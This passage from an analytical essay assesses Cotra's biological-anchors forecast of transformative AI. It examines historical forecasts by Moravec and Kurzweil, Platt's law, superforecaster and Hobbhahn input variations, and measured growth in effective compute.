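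Yudkowsky shifts his own dates somewhat later because events have tended to take longer than he expected, which is evidence of an error in a known direction. He made no specific shift towards 2050, and says that reading Cotra's report did not affect his estimate at all. Giving the report no weight is defensible if he is right that the comparison with brains provides almost no information. He comes close to a general policy of giving disagreement no weight when he says that Humbali's "existence alone is not an argument". Such a policy is harder to defend, because an informed person's disagreement is at least a reason to check whether they have noticed something.

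He does raise a fair question about whom to defer to. Humbali wants forecasters to move towards the people he spends time with and regards as credible, whose opinions happen to lie evenly on both sides of his own. He is horrified by the suggestion of surveying everyone on Earth instead, which would give a different target.

Agreement among forecasters also counts for less if they have been reading each other. Alexander noticed that the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052, the same as Cotra's model, but its users could have read her report. A survey of 352 AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues came out before her report, so its median of 2062, for AI that outperforms people at all tasks, can't have been based on it. Someone who has already moved towards Cotra's forecast should be wary of moving again because the Metaculus median matches hers, but could reasonably give the survey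 some separate weight.

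## Testing the method on past forecasts and past technology

A forecasting method, like a forecaster, deserves more weight if it has done well on similar questions. Yudkowsky subtitled *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* "The Trick That Never Works" and names three people who tried the trick before Cotra: Moravec in 1988, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil in about 2001, and the anonymous poster who added up evolution's computation in 2006. He also asks how Cotra's assumptions would have done on technologies that already exist.

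### What Moravec predicted

In Yudkowsky's telling, Moravec expected strong AI in about 2010. Shulman, Christiano and other commenters thought this unfair, and Moravec's own writings support them.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls how he made the forecast in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. He started with the retina, the part of the nervous system he could best compare with computer vision, and estimated that a computer would need 10^9 operations a second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10^13 operations a second for the whole brain. He then extended the historical fall in computing costs to estimate when people could afford that much computing power.

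Moravec's date for a human-equivalent machine depends on how much people are willing to spend on it. In a passage of his book that Christiano quotes in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Moravec says the machine would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Yudkowsky uses the earlier date, which is for the $10 million supercomputer. Another commenter found the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" in the book, which points to 2028.

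Moravec did not base his date for AI on supercomputers because, by the mid-1980s, he doubted that anyone would build one for AI. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he added that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec may have been updating a forecast that had begun to look bad. But the 1988 book already contained both prices and both dates, so 2028 is the better reading of his forecast.

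Moravec's dates changed over his career. A 1995 *Wired* headline, recorded by Elon University, gave his date as 2040, and his 1999 *Rise of the Robots* opens with a date of 2050.

| Year of forecast | What Moravec expected | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Enough computing power, given a project on the scale of Apollo | about 1984 | 10 |
| Late 1970s | Enough in a supercomputer, given a weapons laboratory's level of effort | late 1990s | 20 |
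| 1988 | Enough in a cheap computer | about 2028 | 40 |
| 1995 | Robots as smart as people | 2040 | 45 |
| 1998 | Enough in a $1,000 machine | 2020s | 22 to 31 |
| 1999 | Robot brains start to rival human intelligence | 2050 | 51 |

Most of this delay came from Moravec's view of what people would pay for, and little came from changes in the biology. Between 1974 and 1998, he raised his estimate of the brain's computation a hundredfold, from 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second. He had found that the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold every decade, so at that rate the higher estimate added ten years to his forecast. Over the same period, the budget he assumed shrank from a few billion dollars to $1,000, which added more than thirty years.

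### How the forecast has turned out

Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. He forecast a machine capable of 10^13 operations a second by 2010. He reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech exceeded that speed by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers, at a cost of about $6 million. He also forecast that a $1,000 machine would reach the same speed by 2030. Cotra's model, with her 2022 corrections, provides a rough check on this second forecast. It estimates that a dollar bought about 10^18 FLOP in 2020, so $1,000 already bought 10^13 operations a second for three years.

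Moravec's date for human-level AI, 2028, is still two years away. When a *New York* magazine journalist asked him in July 2026 whether the prediction still held, he said things were more or less on track and would not take much longer, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026). Some current forecasters are just as bold. The AI Futures Project now expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly designs better AI, to begin in 2027, as jefftk (2026) notes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

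If AI does arrive when Moravec forecast, it will have been developed differently from how he expected. In an interview summarised in Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026), he concedes that he expected people to program advanced AI as a set of modules for particular abilities, and did not expect networks that develop their abilities from data to progress so quickly. His forecast treated 10^13 operations a second as enough, but a machine running at that speed would need nearly a thousand years to train GPT-3.

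Moravec had seen part of this by 1998, when he wrote that factories might train programs on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, then copy the results into every robot. A year on such a machine would come to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than Google used for PaLM. But he still based his date for AI on the price of the robot's own computer. He also thought $20 million was too much to spend on imitating a person, and companies have since spent far more. Leaving out training pushes the forecast earlier, and assuming small budgets pushes it later. These errors could cancel out, so a correct date would be only modest evidence for his method.

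### Kurzweil and the evolution estimate

Kurzweil's forecast has done worse. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* reports that he calculated that matching a human brain takes 2 × 10^16 operations a second and that a $1,000 computer would manage this in 2023. At the rough prices used above, $1,000 bought about a thousandth of that computing power in 2023.

Kurzweil's figure for the brain was 2,000 times Moravec's figure from 1988, yet his date was several years earlier. On Moravec's trend of a hundredfold per decade, a factor of 2,000 takes more than sixteen years, which would have put Kurzweil's date in the mid-2040s. He got 2023 by expecting prices to fall much faster. The same method of measuring brains and extrapolating chips can therefore give dates decades apart, depending on which inputs are combined.

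Yudkowsky also objected, at a talk in about 2004, that Kurzweil had extended his price trend to 2059, decades after computers would match the brain, as if thinking machines would not speed up research on chips. Kurzweil replied that faster research by AI was what would keep the trend going. Cotra's 2020 model also leaves out help from AI along the way.

The 2006 estimate cannot be tested in the same way because it came without a date. Yudkowsky gives the figure as 10^43 operations, though he remembers it only as "10^40-something". That figure is close to the 10^41 FLOP that Cotra later used for evolution. Karnofsky suspects that the poster meant it as a soft upper bound, and nothing since 2006 contradicts that reading.

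Of these three forecasts, one is still open and looks respectable, one was wrong about hardware, and one is impossible to score. This record doesn't justify saying that the method never works, and it is far too short to establish that the method does work.

### Compared with what?

In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Christiano argued more generally that anyone who says a forecasting method has failed historically should name the method they would have used instead. He thought biology-based forecasts had done relatively well against the alternatives, but he was open to evidence that something else had worked better. Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, answered that good forecasters often can't spell out their methods but can still offer useful criticism. Christiano agreed, but maintained that "never works" is a claim about a track record and is hard to support without a comparison.

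Moravec's account contains one such comparison, with the view of his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. McCarthy held the orthodox view of the 1970s that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI. He thought the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, and jokingly put the number needed at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". AI researchers then worked with about a million operations a second, a millionth of even Moravec's lowest estimate for the brain, and Moravec encountered the view that he was horribly pessimistic. He was much closer to the truth about hardware than McCarthy. McCarthy's view also gave no date, so forecasters could not have used it to estimate when human-level AI would arrive.

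Yudkowsky's essay includes a second comparison that counts against him. In 1999, as a teenager, he wrote that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He included this because a reader of an early draft thought he should acknowledge it. He denies that it discredits his later arguments, and he is right, but it is hard to prefer that forecast to Moravec's.

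Karnofsky goes further and counts Moravec's forecast in the method's favour. He accepts Yudkowsky's less flattering reading of it as a range of 2010 to 2020, but still finds it impressive for a technology that was decades away, had no roadmap and would be far more capable than anything that existed. Karnofsky's own median was 2060, and most people in 1988 would have said that such machines were nowhere close. Moravec's forecast would look even better if Yudkowsky is right that AI will arrive before 2060.

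This is a fair reply to someone who expects AI soon and cites Moravec as a failure. It is weaker as independent support for Cotra, because the outcome isn't known yet and Karnofsky has to score Moravec against present-day forecasts, including his own. People are also more likely to remember a forecaster from 1988 if his date now looks good, and to forget the many whose dates look wrong.

### Always thirty years away

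Yudkowsky's other historical argument relies on the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years ahead. Cotra's 2020 report fits this pattern, with a median of 2050.

The most famous example is from 1993, when the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge began a speech for NASA by saying that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The figure may be partly a joke. Vinge cited Platt later in the speech, and Yudkowsky suspects that the figure was a deliberate reference to him. Vinge also said, more carefully, that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

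Better evidence comes from a collection of past predictions by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Matthew Barnett plotted Platt's law against these predictions and judged that they largely fit it, at least for a law stated half in jest. Charlie Steiner saw a typical gap of about 35 years between a forecast and the date it predicted, but he thought the data were barely adequate after 1994 and very thin before.

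Karnofsky looked at the same graph and disagreed. He thought a line fitted to the points would lie well away from Platt's and would have predicted a distance of more than thirty years for Cotra. Barnett then fitted one and found that Karnofsky was right. Because a few extreme predictions can pull such a line a long way, he also tried removing every prediction of a date after 2100. The law then looked passable, with a median distance of 25 years.

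Barnett admitted that the cut-off was arbitrary. It also biases the result, because removing the latest dates makes the remaining forecasts look closer and limits recent forecasters more than early ones. A forecast made in 1960 could look up to 140 years ahead and stay in the data, but one made in 2020 could look only 80 years ahead. The data support a looser version of the law, that forecasters tend to say "a few decades".

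It is worth working out what even a perfect thirty-year pattern would show. Let D(t) be the median date that forecasters give in year t. Platt's law is

**D(t) = t + 30**

so the date recedes by a year for every year that passes. If a method really measured when AI will arrive, D(t) would stay roughly level, moving up or down only as new evidence came in. Forecasts that recede this steadily suggest that the thirty years comes from somewhere else, perhaps from what sounds reasonable. Thirty years is soon enough to be interesting and late enough that the forecaster will rarely have to answer for it.

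A sound median forecast would also recede if AI had the same chance of arriving each year. With a yearly chance of 2.3%, the median is always thirty years away, and there is a one-in-four chance that sixty years pass without AI. On this reading, a constant distance shows that forecasters have no information about timing beyond the yearly chance. That would still count against a model whose date is supposed to come from measurements of brains and chips.

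Platt's law, however, describes forecasts by many people using different methods, so it is weak evidence about any one forecaster or method. Moravec's forecasts ranged from 10 to 51 years ahead. To test Cotra's method, someone would have to run it as of several earlier years and see whether the forecast date moves later.

Yudkowsky's Open Philanthropy character says that the report tries to do this, and that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if used in earlier years. If so, it would have put transformative AI fifty years away in 2000 and forty years away in 2010, which breaks Platt's law. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could have got this result at the time. He argues that people looking back can choose among a thousand trends and will naturally pick ones that led to the present.

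Running Cotra's method "as of 1998" requires choosing a trend in chip prices. Moravec wrote that year that computer performance seemed to be doubling every 12 months. A forecaster who extended that pace to 2020 would have expected a four-million-fold improvement, while Cotra's slower trend of a doubling every 2.5 years gives less than a five-hundredfold improvement. These inputs differ by four orders of magnitude, and someone who already knows about the later slowdown will find the lower one more natural. A fair test would have to take its inputs from documents of the time, including the training method, which hardly anyone then used.

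Yudkowsky also suggests that the model's adjustable inputs allowed it to produce a forecast of thirty years, and he cites the rate of algorithmic progress as an example. That is a poor example, because the model limits total progress, so a faster rate barely changes the medium-horizon date. But his broader suspicion is reasonable, because Cotra's conservative and aggressive settings gave medians 70 and 20 years ahead, respectively.

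Forecasts since 2020 have departed from Platt's law. In 2022 the law implied a median of 2052, 30 years away, but Cotra had moved hers to 2040, only 18 years away. Astral Codex Ten now describes a debate over dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

### Old methods with more computation

The last test applies Cotra's assumption about algorithms to existing technology. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, then researchers limited to older methods should be able to match a newer result by using more computation, with one extra doubling for every two to three years they go back. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives two examples:

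- GPT-2 was OpenAI's language model of 2019, built on the Transformer, a network design from 2017. Researchers should have been able to match it with the earlier designs and only about twice the computation.
- AlphaGo was the DeepMind program that reached professional level at Go in the mid-2010s. Researchers should have been able to match it with the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computation.

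By the same reasoning, with about fifty times the computation, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match anything that deep learning had achieved by 2021. Yudkowsky thinks this is obviously false. In 2006, researchers were only beginning to publish ways of training networks more than a few layers deep. A year later, the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 separate models. Yudkowsky says the team didn't train one larger model instead because larger networks of that period either didn't improve much or didn't work at all, so extra computation would have been of little use.

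Kosoy raised similar cases in the comments. She asked whether the search technique behind traditional chess programs could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra computation, and whether chatbots like ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' statements into questions, could ever compete with GPT-3. Another commenter guessed that Cotra would call her halving time an average, with much faster progress on some tasks. That reply defends the average but doesn't show whether TAI is one of the faster tasks.

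Cotra replied that the examples don't quite test her definition of the computation required in a given year, which gives a hypothetical team a few years to improve its methods. A team starting on Go in 2006 could have kept developing new methods until as late as 2011. She thought a team with that much time could have matched GPT-2 a couple of years early with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years early with significantly more, but she was not sure how many times more.

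The reply shows that Yudkowsky's version of the test is too strict, but it also makes the claim very hard to check. Nobody ran the project, and its result depends on whether a well-funded team in 2006 would have discovered deep learning within five years. If it would have, the computation required for Go was large but finite. If not, no amount would have been enough, and the requirement fell from infinity to an affordable amount when the right methods appeared, rather than halving every few years.

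Chess is the one case where gains from both software and hardware have been measured. Christiano compared Fritz with Stockfish 8 and estimated that, for play at the 1995 level, software gave a gain of about fiftyfold and hardware far more than a thousandfold. He chose Stockfish 8 because later versions rely on trained neural networks, and he wanted to exclude computation used during development. The two programs are about two decades apart, so a fiftyfold gain means the computation needed for that level of play halved roughly every three and a half to four years, which is slower than Cotra assumed for TAI.

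No such rate describes the level of 2015, which was practically out of the old programs' reach. Steiner offered a rough formula for why the level matters so much. Ignoring constants, he supposed that a program's playing strength E depends on its computation C and the date t of its software as

**E = log(log C) + t**

Extra computation adds less and less strength, while better software adds strength at a steady rate. If available computation C grows exponentially with time t, log C grows in proportion to t, and strength rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The first term comes from hardware and the second from software, so progress comes mostly from hardware at first and mostly from software later.

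The formula also gives the extra computation old software needs to match newer software. A program from date 0 matches one from date t only if it has C^(e^t) operations where the newer program has C. The same improvement in software is therefore worth a different factor of computation at each level of play. If e^t is 2, for example, the old program needs the square of the newer program's computation. When the newer program uses 10^6 operations, the old one needs 10^12, a million times as many. When the newer one uses 10^9, the old one needs a billion times as many.

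Steiner warned that this was guesswork and that other problems may behave differently. But if progress towards TAI resembles progress in chess, no single halving time describes it, and a rate taken from tasks that machines can already perform may be a poor guide. Cotra's model also rules out TAI this century if the methods of 2020 are not enough, so it cannot represent a discovery in, say, 2030 that makes a previously impossible task affordable.

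## Replacing the model's assumptions with other estimates and measured trends

Cotra's model uses inputs that other people can estimate for themselves and, over time, measure. A critic can keep the model's structure, put in different numbers and see whether the median stays near 2050. This test shows anyone who accepts the framework how much the median year depends on each input. Someone who rejects the comparison with brains altogether will learn little from it, since most versions of the test still rely on that comparison.

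Two such tests used judgments from 2022. One gave a median of about 2090 and the other about 2036.

### Inputs from a forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts on such risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Three of the questions were close to inputs in Cotra's model. They concerned the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI training run, and how efficiently researchers could train a network to recognise images. Hadshar and the institute turned the superforecasters' median answers, from 31 or 32 people per question, into inputs for the model.

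| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (as revised in 2022) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| That cost doubles every | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

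The forecasters' questions did not exactly match the model's inputs. Forecasters had to predict a chip's retail price at release, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts large companies get. This difference explains most of the gap in the first row. The forecasters' figure for algorithms applies only to image recognition, where Cotra thought progress would be easier than on TAI.

| Inputs to the model | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
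|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Their most aggressive values | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Their most conservative values | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The aggressive row combines the forecasters' 5th percentile for prices with their 95th percentiles for spending and algorithms, and the conservative row does the reverse. Hadshar treats the two rows as roughly a 90% interval. The range is probably wider than a 90% interval because it requires all three inputs to be extreme at once, yet Cotra's 46% for 2050 lies outside it. The experts' answers were about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's but mostly led to similar outputs. Only their most aggressive values put the chance for 2050 above Cotra's, at 51%.

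In the worked example for the medium horizon, a project can afford the median requirement in 2044 with Cotra's numbers. The table below shows the effect of changing one input at a time, to identify which inputs cause the delay.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Medium-horizon crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Largest budget starts at $35 million | 2048 |
| Prices halve every 4.1 years | 2054 |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years | 2056 |
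| Algorithms halve the requirement every 1.6 years | 2043 |
| All the superforecasters' inputs | 2080 |

This agrees with Hadshar's finding that the growth of spending matters most and chip prices come second. The combined delay is about ten years longer than the sum of the separate delays, because a low starting budget takes longer to make up when growth is slow. The forecasters' optimism about algorithms does little to shorten the delay, because the model still caps algorithmic gains at a thousandfold. Hadshar also tried slowing the forecasters' algorithmic progress, to allow for TAI being harder than image recognition, and the outputs barely changed.

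The tournament had no question about how much computation TAI requires. This limits the exercise because the superforecasters' estimates matter far less if the requirement is assumed to be low. Under the lifetime hypothesis, for example, their estimates delay the crossing only from about 2029 to about 2033.

The superforecasters' own median was not 2090 either. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13% and the chance of TAI by 2070 at 3.75%, with TAI defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Cotra's model gives 35% for 2070 with their inputs, so they must have disagreed with more than her trends. Their answers also conflict with one another. They gave such growth only a 3% chance by 2100, but the chance by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2070. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they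 also gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. A critic citing the superforecasters against Cotra could therefore arrive at very different dates depending on which answer they used.

### What the largest training runs cost

The superforecasters expected spending on a single training run to reach $35 million by 2024, $100 million by 2030 and about $300 million by 2050. Epoch AI estimated that a developer had already spent more than $35 million on one run by July 2023, when Hadshar's article appeared. Epoch later put the cost of training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, at about $400 million, more than the forecast for 2050.

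Cotra's estimate of $1 billion for the most expensive training run of 2025 looks too high by a factor of up to 2.5, if no other run that year cost much more than GPT-4.5. Her conservative estimate of $300 million was closer. When she revised her forecast in 2022, she became less confident that there would be a billion-dollar run by 2025.

The forecasters' written reasons show how they went wrong. Some thought costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others expected cost-cutting at Meta and Google to reduce spending, or thought a shortage of text would limit GPT-4 to about the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla. In one team, five of the eight people who forecast chip prices used faulty data, and some participants relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future prices higher than those already available.

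One team's summary describes two ways of estimating the cost of training. People with low forecasts multiplied the cost of current projects by a modest factor. People with high forecasts followed Cotra and asked what companies could afford and what a valuable system would be worth to them. The second method did much better over three years. It may do worse over thirty, but the first group's errors about 2024 are a good reason to give their figures for 2050 little weight. Their median of 2090 is therefore poor evidence that 2050 was too early.

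### The same model with a median of 2036

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn changed both the model's estimate of what transformative AI requires and the trends it assumes.

| | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation a model needs, relative to a brain | 10 times | about a third | a tenth |
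| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Weight on the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses | 25% | 34% | 56% |
| Weight on the genome and evolution hypotheses | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Median | about 2052 | about 2036 | about 2032 |

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would be less efficient than a brain. Hobbhahn thinks it could be more efficient, so his first change cuts the model's computation thirtyfold. He reasons that a person has to learn from one lifetime of experience and cannot spread the learning over many bodies, so the brain may be larger than a machine with more data would need to be. The change also cuts the number of parameters thirtyfold, and a model with fewer parameters needs fewer training examples. In Cotra's formula, the smaller computation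 and the fewer examples together reduce the training requirement about 500-fold, which alone moves the medium-horizon crossing from 2044 to about 2037.

Hobbhahn says he collected his disagreements with Cotra before he knew which way they would move the date. Only one, a belief that chips would improve more slowly than she expected, made the date later. He eventually withdrew it because he had not accounted for the gains from specialised circuits and less precise arithmetic. In 2022 his model's median was 2036, but he gave 2041 as his own to allow for wars, economic crises and things he had not thought of. By December 2023 his own median was 2030 or earlier, which was before even the date from the aggressive version of his model.

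Forecasts made in the same year thus produced medians 54 years apart in the same model. The framework made the disagreement easy to locate but did not show which numbers were right.

### How fast effective compute has grown

Six years of data can settle some of the model's assumptions. Alexander's review in Astral Codex Ten draws on work by John Crox, who in 2025 put Epoch's measurements into a later model by Tom Davidson, which added AI's own contribution to research to a framework like Cotra's. Alexander concludes that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Crox's figures are about 12-fold for actual growth and 2.5-fold for expected growth.

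| Growth per year | Cotra's settings after 2025 | Epoch's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4-fold | about 2.6-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold | about 1.35-fold |
| Length of training runs | left out | included in the row below |
| Computation in the largest run | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold (Alexander) or 4- to 5-fold (Crox) |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | about 3-fold |
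| Effective compute | 2.3- to 2.6-fold | 10.7-fold (Alexander) or about 12-fold (Crox) |

Cotra's and Davidson's settings each multiply out to about 2.5. Alexander's 3.6 is also his figure for the measured growth of computation alone, so he may have copied the wrong number. In Cotra's model, the average for the 2020s as a whole is not far from 3.6, because she expected the largest budget to double about every six months until 2025. But her later dates depend mainly on the slower growth after 2025.

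The two measured totals differ because Crox uses a higher estimate for the growth of computation. Epoch's own figures of 2.6-fold growth in spending and 1.35-fold growth in computation per dollar imply 3.5-fold growth in computation, but its headline figure at the time was 4.6-fold. Crox notes that the estimate for chips is sensitive to the years chosen.

The choice between 10.7 and 12 makes little difference to the date, whereas the gap between either figure and 2.5 is enormous. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the time needed to cross twelve orders of magnitude, which is Alexander's rough figure for the whole gap, is

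**years = 12 ÷ log₁₀ G**

This gives 30 years at 2.5-fold growth, 22 years at 3.6-fold, a little under 12 years at 10.7-fold, and about 11 years at 12-fold. A forecaster who started from 2020 would get 2050 at 2.5-fold growth and 2032 at 10.7-fold.

The table overstates Cotra's error on spending because it compares her assumptions for the years after 2025 with measurements mostly from before then. Her model implied that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 gives about 2 × 10^26, so she slightly overestimated the amount of computation. The error up to 2025 came from her assumptions about algorithms. Her settings start algorithmic gains in 2025, but a threefold yearly gain since 2020 would already have multiplied the value of each FLOP by more than 200.

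### Correcting the algorithms

Alexander writes that correcting only the assumption about algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. In her model, this is true only if the correction also removes the limit on how far algorithms can improve. The table shows the year in which a project can afford the median requirement for the medium horizon.

| Growth used | With the thousandfold limit | Without the limit |
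|---|---|---|
| Cotra's settings | 2044 | 2044 |
| Algorithms gain threefold a year from 2020 | 2043 | 2032 |
| Computation also grows 3.6-fold a year | 2034 | 2030 |

(The last row assumes that budgets can keep growing without a ceiling.) Correcting the rate moves the forecast about a year earlier if the limit is kept, and twelve years earlier if it is removed. The limit was therefore at least as important an assumption as the halving time, though people discussing the forecast mention it much less. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, their total gain passed the hundredfold limit for the short horizon in 2024 and the thousandfold limit for the medium horizon in 2026.

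Several estimates of the rate are now available. The yearly gains below follow from the halving times.

| Estimate | Halving time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's settings | 24 to 42 months | 1.2- to 1.4-fold |
| Superforecasters, for image recognition | 19 months | 1.5-fold |
| Image recognition from 2012 to 2019 (Cotra's main source) | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Software for a class of optimisation problems from 1996 to 2017 | 13 months | 1.9-fold |
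| Epoch's estimate of December 2022 | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Epoch's figure in Alexander's review | just under 8 months | 3-fold |

Cotra's decision to lengthen the halving time explains only about a third of her shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude per year, and most of the shortfall was already in her source. Alexander attributes the source's shortfall to researchers measuring progress on an easy task, where they had already found most of the improvements that were easy to find. Later work found that the apparent speed of progress varies by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

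If that is right, the model shouldn't use a single rate for all tasks, and the threefold figure is no more certain to apply to TAI than the 16-month one. Crox adds that algorithmic gains might not act as a simple multiplier on computation.

Effective training compute also misses some of the progress in AI. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) points out that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with probably less than ten times the computation of GPT-4, although each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Some of the improvement came from letting models compute for longer while they answer, which Cotra's model doesn't count. A commenter on that essay replied that this added about two years of progress and would soon cost more than hiring people. Even if two years is an underestimate, the effect is small compared with an error of around twenty years.

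### What Crox changed in the requirement

Crox ran Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers and also reduced the computation needed for full automation of the economy from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. Alexander says that Crox's run gives AGI in 2030, but he mentions only Epoch's numbers.

The reduction depends on Crox's estimate that the best AI of late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP and could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, weighted by economic value. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP than automating 1% of them. Starting from 2.5%, Crox calculated that full automation was a little over five orders of magnitude away.

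| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Faster growth alone saves about five years, and the lower requirement alone saves eight. These savings overlap because faster growth saves less time when the requirement is lower. Of the eleven years or so between the first row and the last, growth accounts for three to five, depending on which change is made first, so measured trends account for less than half of the revision. Crox then allowed for a slowdown in spending and research and ran faster and slower scenarios, which together gave his headline forecast of about 2030.

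Unlike Epoch's measured trends, his 2.5% is a rough estimate. He considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable and admitted that the figure was hard to ground in data. His conservative scenario assumes that AI could automate 1% of research tasks and that full automation would take eight orders of magnitude more compute, which raises the requirement to 10^35 FLOP. Still, his approach has an advantage over Cotra's because people can update their estimates of current AI's abilities every few months, whereas nobody can observe how efficient a transformative model is compared with a brain until somebody builds one.

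### How few assumptions the date depends on

Well before these data existed, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two assumptions that Cotra had not studied closely. His main example was the falling price of computation. In the model, the chance of TAI by 2100 would drop from 78% to 34% if prices never fell again, and to 52% if they fell nearly a thousandfold and then stopped.

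Those figures show that cheap chips matter in the second half of the century, but the model doesn't just restate Moore's law, the old trend of chips getting steadily better. The compute requirement is spread over some twenty orders of magnitude, so each tenfold fall in price adds only about six percentage points of probability. Price also matters much less over ten or twenty years, when budgets and algorithms matter more. Alexander never fully understood the Moore's law objection, but he credits nostalgebraist with a better one, made almost in passing, that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on very little research. That forecast turned out to be the assumption that mattered most.

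Cotra discussed which inputs were important and gave readers a spreadsheet in which to change them. Hobbhahn objected that the model used single values for chip prices and algorithmic progress instead of distributions that change over time, which made the final curve too narrow. Alexander agrees, and thinks a formal sensitivity analysis with such distributions would have shown in 2020 that algorithmic progress was crucial.

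A rough example shows how using a distribution instead of fixed values would have changed the forecast. Cotra's curve gave about 8% by 2030. If effective compute instead grew 10.7-fold a year with no limit on algorithmic progress, it would reach the medium-horizon median late in 2030, and a little under half of the probability lies below that point. A forecaster in 2020 who gave the faster growth a 25% chance and Cotra's settings 75% would have put the chance of affordable TAI by the end of 2030 at about 17%, roughly double Cotra's figure. The fixed values left out the faster growth, but to include it, someone would have had to consider threefold yearly algorithmic gains plausible when the main published measurement was 1.7-fold.

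Alexander also tested the biological part by removing anchors. He reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The worked example partly supports this. With the medium horizon alone, the median is 2044, eight years earlier than the full model's 2052, and part of that difference comes from the 10% that Cotra reserved for "none of these is enough". This is a larger change than Alexander describes, but smaller than the effect of correcting the growth rates.

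*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* rejects this defence. It compares Cotra to an economist who forecasts ordinary growth but also gives 10% to the return of Christ and 10% to a gift of alien technology. Even if the two extremes cancelled, a prime minister would still doubt the rest of the forecast. The comparison is unfair to the evolution anchor, which is at least a rough upper estimate of a real process, and the essay presents it as deliberately exaggerated. But the underlying point is sound, because cancellation depends on the weights Cotra chose and does not show whether the middle anchor is right.

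The same essay explains when to trust a chain of guesses. If an estimate is the product of five quantities and each guess is wrong by about a factor of two, independent errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But a single guess that is wrong by a factor of a million makes the product useless. For the central anchor, the horizon length could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and Hobbhahn's different view of the brain's efficiency changes the requirement by a factor of 500.

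An error in the compute requirement shifts the forecast date less when effective compute grows faster. An error of three orders of magnitude moves the date by seven and a half years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but by only three years if it grows 10.7-fold. Alexander is therefore right that the choice of anchor matters less than it seemed to in 2020, provided that growth stays fast until effective compute reaches the requirement.

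### Has the 2050 forecast failed?

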